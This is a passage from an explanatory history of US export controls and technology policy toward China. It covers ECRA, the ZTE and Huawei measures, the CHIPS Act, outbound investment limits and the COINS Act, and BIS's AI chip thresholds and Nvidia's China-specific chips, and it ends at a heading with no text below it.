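The requirement to list foreign persons gave the Entity List a firm basis in statute. BIS first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that diverted goods to weapons programmes. It later extended the list to anyone whose activities ran against American security or foreign policy. By fiscal year 2020 the list had 1,644 entries. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decide who goes on it.

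The act also restored much of the enforcement power lost when the old law expired. BIS agents can now issue subpoenas, carry firearms, make arrests and run undercover operations on their own authority. The maximum civil penalty rose from $250,000 to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. In exchange, Congress gave up some oversight. Under the 1979 act, foreign policy controls had to be renewed every year, with a report to Congress on what they had achieved, and the commerce secretary had to testify about them annually. ECRA dropped both requirements, though the secretary must still send Congress a yearly report on the controls as a whole.

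### Rules that take effect at once

A federal agency that wants to make a new regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments, publish a final version and wait 30 days before applying it. Anyone the regulation harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. ECRA exempts BIS from nearly all of this. It requires only that the president notify the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee before changing the export regulations and explain why, and neither committee can stop the change.

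If BIS decides that chips above a certain speed should need a licence for China, it can publish the rule and apply it the same day, once the other departments have agreed and the two committees have had notice. A chip company that thinks the threshold makes no technical sense cannot ask a court to review BIS's reasoning, although it could still argue that the rule violates the Constitution. A company that BIS wants to fine gets a formal hearing, but a foreign company that BIS puts on the Entity List can only ask officials to remove it, even though the listing may cost it far more than a fine.

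The 1979 act contained a similar exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on government procedure, called it unnecessary and recommended that Congress repeal it. The Conference accepted that export control was a sensitive area and wanted court review that would interfere as little as possible with foreign policy. Congress kept the exemption. The main argument for it is speed, because a buyer who sees a proposed ban coming can stockpile the goods before it takes effect.

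A president can loosen controls just as quickly, as when BIS eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China in January 2026. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, conclude that the constraints on executive export controls are more political than legal. ECRA therefore did well on two of the three tests, since it took legal force and, unlike its predecessors, cannot lapse through inaction. But it protects BIS's authority to impose controls much better than it protects any particular control.

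### The ban on ZTE

While the defence bill was moving through Congress, the administration imposed one of its harshest ever export penalties on ZTE, then abandoned it. ZTE had built telecommunications networks in Iran with American equipment, shipped equipment to North Korea, and lied to investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a denial order, which bars anyone from taking part in export transactions with the company, but suspended it for seven years provided ZTE complied with the settlement.

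ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible, but according to the Commerce Department's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), it had paid them full bonuses. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018. ZTE relied on American suppliers for its phones and network equipment, and it soon announced that it was shutting down.

The Commerce Department had described the order as a regulatory action unrelated to trade. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many Chinese jobs were at stake. China demanded action on ZTE in the trade talks that May and June, and according to Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018), Trump also wanted Chinese help with North Korea. Under a settlement reached on 7 June, ZTE paid a further $1 billion,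 put $400 million in escrow and replaced its board and senior managers. It also accepted a compliance team chosen by and answerable to BIS for ten years. The Commerce Department (2018) lifted the ban in July but left a new suspended order in place.

Senators from both parties had meanwhile added an amendment to the defence bill that would have reinstated the penalties as soon as the president signed it. The Senate passed the $716 billion bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE* called this a sharp rebuke to the president, but most senators would have supported the defence bill in any case, so the vote does not show how many would have backed the ZTE ban on its own or voted to override a veto of it.

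The House version had no such ban on sales, only a ban on federal purchases of ZTE products. In July the conference negotiators dropped the Senate's sales ban and kept the purchasing ban. Accounts of why they did so differ:

- Congressional sources told Foreign Policy that the Congressional Budget Office had counted the amendment as a cost, because it would forgo $1.3 billion from ZTE's penalty. One of those sources thought the estimate was real but served as cover, since Congress could have found the money elsewhere.
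- Several sources also said that the White House had lobbied hard against the provision.
- Senator Marco Rubio, who had helped to write the amendment, said that giving way on ZTE was the price of a deal on foreign-investment screening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump’s deal with China’s ZTE untouched* (2018).

These explanations are compatible, and the budget estimate seems the weakest. White House opposition would have mattered even without the estimate, because the negotiators wanted the president to sign the rest of the bill.

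The ban took legal force in a day and brought a company of almost 75,000 people close to collapse, but it lasted three months. The settlement is defensible if the aim was to make ZTE obey the law, since it gave BIS far closer supervision of the company. But BIS had imposed the ban because ZTE broke an earlier settlement, and the new suspended order would deter ZTE only if it believed that a president would let BIS enforce it. Despite the concession, the trade talks had broken down by 20 July, and the United States had put tariffs on $34 billion of Chinese goods.

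### Foreign investment and federal purchases

The investment law that Rubio mentioned, the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), strengthened the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of officials from several departments that reviews foreign investments for security risks. Previously, CFIUS could review only deals that could give a foreign buyer control of an American business. FIRRMA let it also review some smaller stakes in businesses that handle critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. For example, CFIUS can now review a deal in which a Chinese fund buys a tenth of an American chip designer and gets a board seat, even if the fund doesn't gain control.

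FIRRMA's reach depended partly on BIS, because the law's definition of critical technologies includes the emerging and foundational technologies that ECRA told officials to identify. In November 2018 BIS asked for comments on 14 broad categories, among them AI and microprocessors. Industry groups urged it to keep any controls narrow, and it did. Fergusson and colleagues found that by June 2021 BIS had controlled only specific items, such as software that automates the analysis of satellite and other geospatial images. Wassenaar members had already agreed to control several of the others, including software for designing EUV lithography masks.

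Members of Congress complained that BIS's delay made it harder for CFIUS to screen investments. The gap was only partial, because technologies already under export control also counted as critical. FIRRMA has stayed in force, but BIS's slowness limited how fully CFIUS could enforce it. BIS moved much faster with the Entity List, which let it act against a single company without defining a whole field of technology.

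Section 889 of the defence act bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese companies, and from using federal grants or loans to pay for it. From August 2020 it also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment as a substantial part of their systems. This second stage reached much further, because even a company that wanted to sell the government office furniture, for example, had to check its own phone network.

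Section 889 survived conference because both chambers had voted for some version of it and it left Trump's deal with ZTE alone. It has lasted because reversing it would take another act of Congress. It does little to govern chips, since it restricts what the government buys from China and has no effect on which chips China can buy.

### Turning the foreign direct product rule on Huawei

In May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing violations of sanctions on Iran. Suppliers then needed a licence to send them anything subject to American export rules, and BIS would normally refuse it. BIS added 46 more affiliates in August. A temporary licence, which BIS extended five times, let suppliers keep existing networks and phones working until August 2020.

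The listing soon hurt Huawei's phone sales abroad, because Google withdrew its Android services from new Huawei handsets. But Huawei could still get its best processors, the Kirin series, which its subsidiary HiSilicon designed in China and TSMC made in Taiwan. TSMC's factories used American machines, but American rules generally did not cover foreign-made chips that one foreign company sold to another. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, called this "a very highly technical loophole".

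The foreign direct product rule offered a way to close this gap. It already covered certain goods made abroad directly from controlled American technology or software. In 2020 BIS extended the rule twice to target Huawei.

| Date | What needed a licence | What Huawei could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Goods already subject to American export rules | Kirin chips from TSMC |
| May 2020 | Also, chips made abroad to Huawei's designs with certain American software or equipment | Standard chips that other companies had designed |
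| August 2020 | Also, other companies' chips made with such software or equipment, if the seller knew they were for Huawei | Chips that BIS licensed or that foundries made without American technology |

The May 2020 rule applied when a factory used certain American chipmaking equipment, made the chip to a design from Huawei or a listed affiliate, and knew that the chip was going to one of them. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, so it took effect before BIS asked for comments. To spare the foundries, BIS exempted chips already in production on 15 May, according to Counterpoint Research. This gave Huawei a few months to receive what it had ordered.

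Huawei could get around the May rule by buying finished processors from another designer, such as MediaTek in Taiwan. In August BIS removed the condition about Huawei's designs. Sellers now needed a licence if they knew that a chip would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the sale as purchaser, intermediary or end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) also listed more of the company's affiliates and ended the temporary licence, apart from a narrow exception for cybersecurity work.

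TSMC's *2020 Annual Report* records that it stopped shipping to Huawei on 15 September 2020. It had little choice, because BIS could have cut off the American equipment its factories ran on. The report also warns of pressure from China, which in January 2021 adopted a "blocking statute" that lets Chinese companies sue multinationals for losses caused by their compliance with foreign laws.

Huawei's chip supply shrank quickly. In August 2020 Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said that its phones had "no chip supply" and that it would stop making its flagship Kirin chips, Fortune (2020) reported. HiSilicon's revenue fell by 81 percent, from $8.2 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2021, according to Gartner figures reported by the South China Morning Post. HiSilicon had supplied 23 percent of the chipsets in 5G phones in 2020, and forecasters expected its share to fall below 5 percent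 in 2021.

Huawei's wider losses are harder to attribute to the chip rules. Its revenue fell by 11 percent in the last quarter of 2020, its first recorded quarterly decline, and its phone shipments outside China fell by 41 percent. But the loss of Google's services had been driving foreign buyers away since 2019, so the figures for HiSilicon are better evidence of the rule's effect. Huawei had stockpiled chips to try to protect itself, which cut its cash flow by 61.5 percent, to $5.4 billion, according to Fortune (2021).

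The 2020 foreign direct product rule on Huawei took legal force more easily than any other measure of the period and had the most visible results. BIS wrote it without a new vote in Congress, and it worked because the leading foundries depended on American equipment. Allied consent mattered less than it had under CoCom. The Biden administration kept the rule.

The US hold on Huawei nevertheless weakened. In 2023 the company released a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with an advanced processor that SMIC, China's leading foundry, had made on a 7-nanometre process. Experts doubted that SMIC could have done this without foreign technology. BIS had put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but it applied a presumption of denial only to export licences for equipment "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometres or below. Much chipmaking equipment works for both older and newer chips, so SMIC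 still had room to buy it. Rubio and Representative Michael McCaul complained at the time that the restriction would be "utterly ineffective".

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside Huawei's latest AI chip, Fortune (2024) reported. Huawei said it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules. The rule depends on what the seller knows, so a buyer can evade it by hiding its connection to Huawei, at least until someone takes the product apart.

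### An emergency order that Commerce was slow to use

In May 2019, the same week that BIS announced Huawei's listing, Trump declared a national emergency under IEEPA over foreign threats to American information technology. His Executive Order 13873 let the commerce secretary block purchases and other transactions within the United States involving technology from companies under the influence of a "foreign adversary". Bradford and colleagues describe it as the instrument for a Huawei ban, but the order did not name Huawei or China. Before using it, the Commerce Department had to write the procedures, decide which countries were adversaries, and build cases.

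The Commerce Department published interim procedures in January 2021, twenty months after Trump's May 2019 order on foreign technology. The first ban under the order came in June 2024, on software from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. Trump had tried to move faster in August 2020, using the national emergency declared in the 2019 order to ban transactions with the Chinese apps TikTok and WeChat. Federal judges blocked both bans before they took effect, in TikTok's case largely because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let a president restrict the exchange of informational materials.

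The delay probably had several causes. The department had decades of experience with export licences but none with policing technology already in use at home. ECRA protects export controls from ordinary rulemaking and court review, but the department had no such protection here, so its cases had to be strong enough to survive a lawsuit. The order was in force from the first day, and successive presidents renewed the emergency each year, but for five years the Commerce Department did not use it to ban any company's products.

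### Paying to remove Huawei's equipment

Many small telephone companies in rural America had bought equipment from Huawei and ZTE because it was cheap. Most of them depended on federal subsidies, and in March 2020 Trump signed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, which barred them from spending those subsidies on equipment that the government considered a security risk. It also required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, to set up a programme to reimburse small carriers for removing and replacing the equipment they already had.

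The act did not provide the money. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion in December 2020, but after the carriers submitted their costs, the FCC concluded in 2022 that the programme needed nearly $5 billion. The FCC could offer most carriers only about 40 percent of their approved costs, so they had to find the rest themselves or leave some of the equipment in place. For a carrier with a few thousand customers spread over several counties, the remaining 60 percent could exceed what it earned in a year.

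Both parties supported the programme, and hardly anyone in Congress argued that the equipment should stay. But proposals to fill the funding gap failed for two years, largely because members could not agree on where the money should come from. The money came through the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, which President Joe Biden signed in December 2024, four years and nine months after Congress told the carriers that the government would pay. The act let the FCC borrow about $3 billion from the Treasury and repay it from an auction of radio frequencies.

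## 2020 to 2025: the CHIPS Act and the long route to limits on investment in China

In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, a bill to subsidise chip factories in the United States. American chip designers depended on TSMC, so a war over Taiwan could have cut off their supply. Congress created the programme first and funded it later, as it had with the programme for rural telephone companies.

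### Nineteen months without money

The Senate voted 96 to 4 in July 2020 to add the chip programme to the annual defence bill. The bill became law on 1 January 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto, which was unrelated to chips. The law required the Commerce Department to give grants for chip factories but provided no money for them.

Senate leaders put the chip money into a much larger bill on competition with China, the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which passed the Senate 68 to 32 in June 2021. House Democrats wrote their own version, the America COMPETES Act, and passed it 222 to 210 in February 2022. Both bills contained about $52 billion for chips. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP 2022), the strongest disagreements were over the trade and foreign relations provisions that each chamber had attached.

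The conference was still working through these in the summer of 2022 when an unrelated dispute stopped it. Democrats were preparing a climate and tax bill that they could pass without Republican votes. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, announced on 30 June that his party would not support the China bill while Democrats pursued the other bill, and Republicans left the negotiations.

Several things then revived the chip money:

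- Companies pressed for a decision before the August recess. Intel had already postponed the ground-breaking ceremony for its factory in Ohio, and the administration warned that chipmakers would build in countries that were already offering subsidies.
- The White House urged Congress to shed many of the measures aimed at China so that the chip subsidies could pass, The Washington Times (2022) reported.
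- In mid-July Senator Joe Manchin, whose vote the Democrats needed, seemed to reject the climate bill. This removed McConnell's reason for blocking the chip money.

Senate leaders abandoned the conference and wrote a new bill around the subsidies. It passed on 27 July by 64 votes to 33, with 17 Republicans in favour, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Passes Chips-Plus Package, House Passage Imminent* (2022). Hours later Manchin announced that he had agreed to a climate bill after all. House Republican leaders told their members to oppose the chip bill, but 24 of them voted for it the next day and it passed by 243 to 187. Biden signed it on 9 August. Democrats had needed at least ten Republican senators to end debate, and some of the 17 might have voted differently if Manchin had made his announcement a day earlier. The programme, which 96 senators had endorsed two years before, may therefore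 have depended on the timing of the climate deal.

The Senate Commerce Committee described the $52.7 billion as emergency funding for provisions already in the 2021 defence act, which Congress had not yet funded. Chipmakers also got a 25 percent tax credit on new factories and equipment, which PwC reported would cost an estimated $24 billion. The same law authorised more than $200 billion for research but did not appropriate the money.

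The new bill left out the trade and foreign relations measures, along with a plan to screen American investment in China. Roll Call (2022) reported that Maria Cantwell, the senator leading the negotiations, had promised to finish the conference and that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer intended to bring a resulting package to the floor in September, but Congress never passed one.

### Limits on China in the grant contract

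A company that took a grant had to accept limits on its business in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Commerce Department set out the details in a rule issued on 25 September 2023, which is meant to stop the money from benefiting foreign adversaries directly or indirectly, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from NIST, the department's standards institute. For ten years after an award, the recipient may not increase the capacity of an advanced chip plant in those countries by more than 5 percent, or of an existing plant for older chips by more than 10 percent. It may build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85 percent of the output serves the host country's market. It also may not do joint research with certain foreign organisations, or license technology to them, where the technology raises security concerns. If the recipient breaks the terms, the department can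 demand the whole award back.

Companies that take CHIPS Act awards agree by contract to limits on expanding in China. An export control, however, binds a company whether or not it agrees, and a foreign government may resent the United States for imposing one on its firms. TSMC, which has a factory in Nanjing, and Samsung, which has a large memory plant in Xi'an, chose to accept awards of up to $6.6 billion and $4.7 billion. The contracts limited both foreign companies' expansion in China without a new treaty or any use of the foreign direct product rule.

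A chipmaker can refuse the money and its conditions, and one that has taken the money can return it if expanding in China becomes worth more. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sargent, Sutter and Singh, 2023), listed the effectiveness of these conditions among the questions Congress might need to examine. For the most advanced chips, the October 2022 export controls already kept much of the necessary equipment out of China, so the contracts probably mattered more for older chips and for companies whose existing Chinese plants had American permission to keep buying equipment.

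### From grants to shares

By the time Biden left office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed binding contracts for most of the act's money for factories. In March 2025, Trump told Congress to get rid of the act. Congress instead raised the act's tax credit to 35 percent that July, as part of Trump's tax law.

The administration kept the awards but began to change their terms. Intel had won a grant of up to $7.9 billion in November 2024 and had received $2.2 billion of it. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would take a 9.9 percent stake in the company for $8.9 billion. That money came from awards Intel had already won, with $5.7 billion from the unpaid part of the grant and $3.2 billion from a separate award to make chips for the military.

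Under the original contract, Intel got its money in stages as it met targets for building and running its factories. The new agreement dropped those targets and released the $5.7 billion early, but kept limits on expansion in certain countries. The government also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion and to share in the profits from the projects it had funded. In return it got shares, but no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Taxpayers could gain if Intel's share price rose, but the department lost its best means of making Intel finish the factories.

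Owning a stake in Intel also gives the government a conflict of interest. China accounted for more than a quarter of Intel's revenue in 2024, and BIS decides which products Intel may sell there. A strict decision could now reduce the value of the government's own shares.

It is debatable whether Congress meant to let the government buy shares in Intel. The act provides for grants, loans and loan guarantees and does not mention buying shares, but it gives the commerce secretary wide latitude over the terms of agreements. Congress did not vote on the Intel deal. The subsidies survived a hostile president better than most executive measures would have, because companies held signed contracts and members of Congress had factories in their districts. However, the president could still change what the government got in return.

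The programme is now coming to an end. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* notes that the Commerce Department receives no money for factory incentives after fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September, and that the 35 percent credit covers only projects that start construction before 31 December 2026. Once the government stops making awards, no new company will sign the conditions on China. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* credits the act with contributing to new factories across the country, but argues that export controls work against the same goal by hindering American companies in research and chip design, where they are strongest.

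### Screening investment in China

Export controls cover goods, software and know-how, but American investors can also help Chinese chip companies with money, contacts and management advice. Congress considered limiting such investment when it wrote FIRRMA in 2018, but dropped or diluted the limits after pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). In May 2021 Cornyn and Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, proposed a government committee that could review such deals one by one and block them, which supporters called a "reverse CFIUS". The House included a version in its 2022 China bill, but the proposal failed when House and Senate negotiators could not agree on a final bill.

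Biden acted without Congress on 9 August 2023, a year after signing the CHIPS Act. In Executive Order 14105, he declared an emergency under IEEPA and directed the Treasury Department to restrict American investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. The Treasury asked for comments and published a proposed rule in July 2024. The final rule took effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office.

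The rule is much narrower than a reverse CFIUS, and the Treasury does not approve deals in advance. A Californian venture fund that wants to buy 15 percent of a Shenzhen start-up developing AI models must find out what the start-up does and classify the deal itself. If the start-up has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations, the fund may not invest. If its largest model took between 10²³ and 10²⁵, the fund may normally invest but must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. Below 10²³, it usually need not report the deal unless the model is meant for certain sensitive uses, such as military or surveillance work. Similarly, investors may not invest in companies that make the most advanced chips and must report investments in most other chipmakers.

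The rule holds investors responsible for what they know and for what a reasonable inquiry would have revealed. It also bars American managers from directing foreign funds to make banned investments. But it exempts shares traded on a stock exchange, and commitments of up to $2 million by passive investors in a fund. The Treasury reasons that an investor who buys listed shares supplies little expertise. Some members of Congress object that such money still helps Chinese companies in strategic industries.

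The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, or roughly five a month, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). It is unclear from the count alone whether the rule deterred investors or whether some failed to report. The Treasury imposed its first penalty in July 2026, fining an American company $200,000 because a subsidiary had put $92,500 into a Chinese AI and robotics company without reporting it, according to KSAT's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The maximum fine is a fixed sum of at least $250,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, so even small investors have a reason to comply. But one fine in eighteen months is little evidence of enforcement.

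### What the statute changed

Members of Congress kept trying to write the restrictions into law. In July 2023 the Senate voted 91 to 6 to add a reporting requirement for investments in China to the defence bill, but the final act left it out. Patrick McHenry, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, opposed the approach and preferred sanctions on named Chinese companies. In December 2024 party leaders included investment limits in a bill to keep the government funded, but the bill collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked it. The shorter bill that replaced it did not include the limits.

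Trump could also have ended Biden's programme. On taking office he told the Treasury to consider whether to modify or rescind it, but by 21 February 2025 he was asking it to consider new or expanded restrictions, according to Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). Congress then passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The Act settled the old dispute between the chambers by including both a Treasury system of bans and notifications and a power to impose sanctions on particular Chinese companies.

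| | Order of 2023 and rule of 2025 | COINS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Emergency powers | Defense Production Act, for seven years |
| Countries | China, with Hong Kong and Macau | Also Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela |
| Technologies | Chips, quantum technology, AI | Also high-performance computing and hypersonic systems |
| Bans | The rule imposes them | The Treasury may impose them |
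| Notifications | The rule requires them | The Treasury must require them |

The last two rows matter most. Under the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), the treasury secretary "may prohibit" investment in the most sensitive technologies but "shall" require investors to report any such investment he does not prohibit. A later administration could therefore lift every ban and still comply with the law, as long as it required investors to report their deals.

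Lifting the bans would take time because the Treasury must publish changes for comment and the act provides for court review. ECRA exempts BIS from both constraints. But the Treasury secretary can immediately exempt a particular activity in the national interest, and need only tell Congress within five business days afterwards.

The act expires on 18 December 2032, according to the partial text in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*. It leaves the president's IEEPA powers intact, so if Congress does not renew it by then, a president could use those powers instead, as presidents did when the Export Administration Act lapsed. The act authorises $150 million a year for two years to run the programme, but Congress must still appropriate the money.

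On 22 October 2026, the Treasury proposed rules to carry out the COINS Act. They would add biotechnology to the restrictions and widen those on AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence". Investment in a Chinese company that develops any AI system, however weak, would be illegal, according to National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026). Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026) says the Treasury no longer believes a single threshold of computing power can reliably distinguish advanced models. Dropping the threshold would avoid the problem of a number that goes out of date, as the 2,000 MTOPS limit did, but it would also ban investment in many companies with no plausible military importance.

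The proposal is not yet in force. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the statute requires final rules on notifications by 13 March 2027. The Treasury published it during a trade truce with China and, as KSAT noted, days after Trump waived sanctions on Russia, one of the countries it would cover. The restrictions have survived one change of government and, so far, a period of bargaining, though a proposal is easy to make and to soften before it becomes final.

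### When an order leads to a statute

The two measures took very different routes.

| Stage | Chip subsidies | Limits on investment in China |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | June 2020 | May 2021 |
| Congress drops or stalls it | July 2022 (conference fails) | July 2022, December 2023, December 2024 |
| Executive acts alone | Not possible | August 2023, in force January 2025 |
| Statute | January 2021 without money, August 2022 with it | December 2025 |
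| Time from first bill to complete statute | 26 months | 55 months |

The subsidies took less than half as long to enact as the investment limits, although they cost far more. Delay was expensive for companies that wanted the money, and the president could not provide it without Congress, which alone can appropriate funds. Biden's order on investment gave supporters of limits much of what they wanted, which made a statute somewhat less urgent but also easier to pass. By December 2025 investors had worked under the resulting rule for almost a year, and some business groups had come to support its narrow approach, so voting for the COINS Act largely meant keeping the existing limits.

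Bradford and colleagues argue that American institutions favour executive-led export controls over large-scale industrial policy. The CHIPS Act is a partial exception because Congress funded it, but its grants and tax credit are nearing their end, which fits their argument.

The record only partly supports a model for chip controls in which a bill fails, the president acts by order, and Congress later makes the result permanent by statute. ECRA also followed years of emergency orders, but Congress took 24 years to pass it. Biden's 2023 order on reporting large AI training runs produced no statute before Trump revoked it, and the 2019 order on foreign technology still rests on emergency powers. Orders seem to become law when the sitting president wants to keep the programme, the companies concerned have come to accept it, and the statute leaves officials free to adjust it.

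The last condition makes the model a weak way to constrain a president. Congress adopted the COINS Act, which gave the Treasury discretion, but dropped the GAIN AI Act from the same defence bill. The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

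## October 2022 to January 2025: chip controls made by regulation

While Congress debated subsidies for chip factories in the summer of 2022, the Biden administration prepared to restrict sales of AI chips to China. The administration didn't need a vote, because ECRA already gave BIS the power to impose such controls. BIS issued them in several rounds, the last in the week before Biden left office.

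### Letters to Nvidia and AMD

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 processor, or the faster upcoming H100, to customers in China and Russia. AMD, another American chip designer, received a similar notice about its best AI chip. Officials did this by letter, because BIS's regulations allow it to inform a single company that particular sales need a licence. Nvidia warned investors that it might lose about $400 million of sales that quarter.

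The letter to Nvidia also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. But a letter binds only the company that receives it, so a competitor with an equally fast chip could have kept selling until BIS wrote to it too. The public learned of these letters only because Nvidia and AMD told their shareholders.

### The rule of October 2022

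Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS turned the letters into a general rule, which kept both measures. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions:

- It scored at least 4,800 when its speed, in trillions of operations per second, was multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

The A100 scored 4,992 and ran its links at exactly 600. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave those chips idle much of the time.

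BIS would normally refuse these licences. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to the same chips, so that a Chinese designer could not order an equivalent from a foundry in Taiwan. According to a former BIS official quoted by Bradford and colleagues, one American tool in a factory with a hundred others is enough to bring its chips under American law.

The rest of the rule aimed to stop China from making such chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese plant that made processors on a 14- or 16-nanometre process or better, or memory chips beyond certain densities. BIS also restricted what Americans could do for these plants, so an American engineer who serviced a machine in one of them without a licence could break the law, even if the machine came from another country.

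Before October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly restricted named Chinese companies, such as Huawei and SMIC, and unlisted companies could buy in their place. The October rule covered every buyer in China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the policy as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few technologies.

### The A800, the H800 and a new yardstick

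Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with links slowed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could leave the processing speed unchanged. In 2023 it did the same to the H100 and sold the result as the H800.

Slower links were less of a handicap than BIS had presumably hoped. DeepSeek said it had matched ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's lower-performance chips. The figure covers one training run, not all the computing power DeepSeek used for research. According to Bradford and colleagues, members of both parties blamed DeepSeek's success on gaps that industry lobbying had helped create in the controls.

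BIS closed the gap in October 2023 with two rules that took effect on 17 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dealt with chips and a companion rule with chipmaking equipment. The chip rule dropped link speed altogether and relied on two numbers that a designer would find harder to adjust cheaply:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

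MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because companies usually count this as two operations. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and BIS counts only the area made on an advanced process.

The H100 can do about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs twice as fast, but each operation has half the bit length, so its TPP is the same. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4.

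Under the new rule, the TPP at which a data-centre chip fell under control depended on its density.

| TPP | A sale to China needed a licence, or at least advance notice to BIS, if performance density was |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any value |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |
| Under 1,600 | Not controlled by this test |

BIS added the density measure because a designer could otherwise divide one powerful processor into several small ones, each with a low TPP, and let the buyer join them together. Cutting a chip in half halves its TPP but doesn't change its density, so a designer who wants to lower the density has to use more silicon for the same performance.

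Nvidia built its next chip for China, the H20, on a die the size of the H100's and left most of its processing power unused.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Performance density | Controlled for China under the 2022 test | Controlled for China under the 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
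| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. At that TPP, a chip was controlled only if its density reached 3.2, and the H20's was 2.9. It had about a seventh of the H100's processing power, but more and faster memory, which TPP does not measure. Memory speed matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users, so the H20 was better for that work than its TPP suggests.

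Exporters use a published threshold to see what they may sell, and designers can use it to build chips that comply. But BIS could change its thresholds, and even what it measured, with a single interim rule, without the report to Congress and the long wait that the 2,000 MTOPS limit had required. The value of that flexibility depends on how quickly BIS uses it. Nvidia had almost a year to sell the A800 before BIS restricted it. The H20 remained legal to export for about eighteen months after the rule it was designed to satisfy, until officials restricted it by letter in April 2025. They reversed that decision in the summer.

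The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to about 40 countries, to make resale to China harder. It covered sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China, so that a Chinese company could no longer buy chips through a foreign subsidiary. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule did not expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power, an omission that later became important.

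At the same time, BIS put two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries on the Entity List, 13 organisations in all. Foundries then needed a licence to make chips for them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

### Memory and foundries

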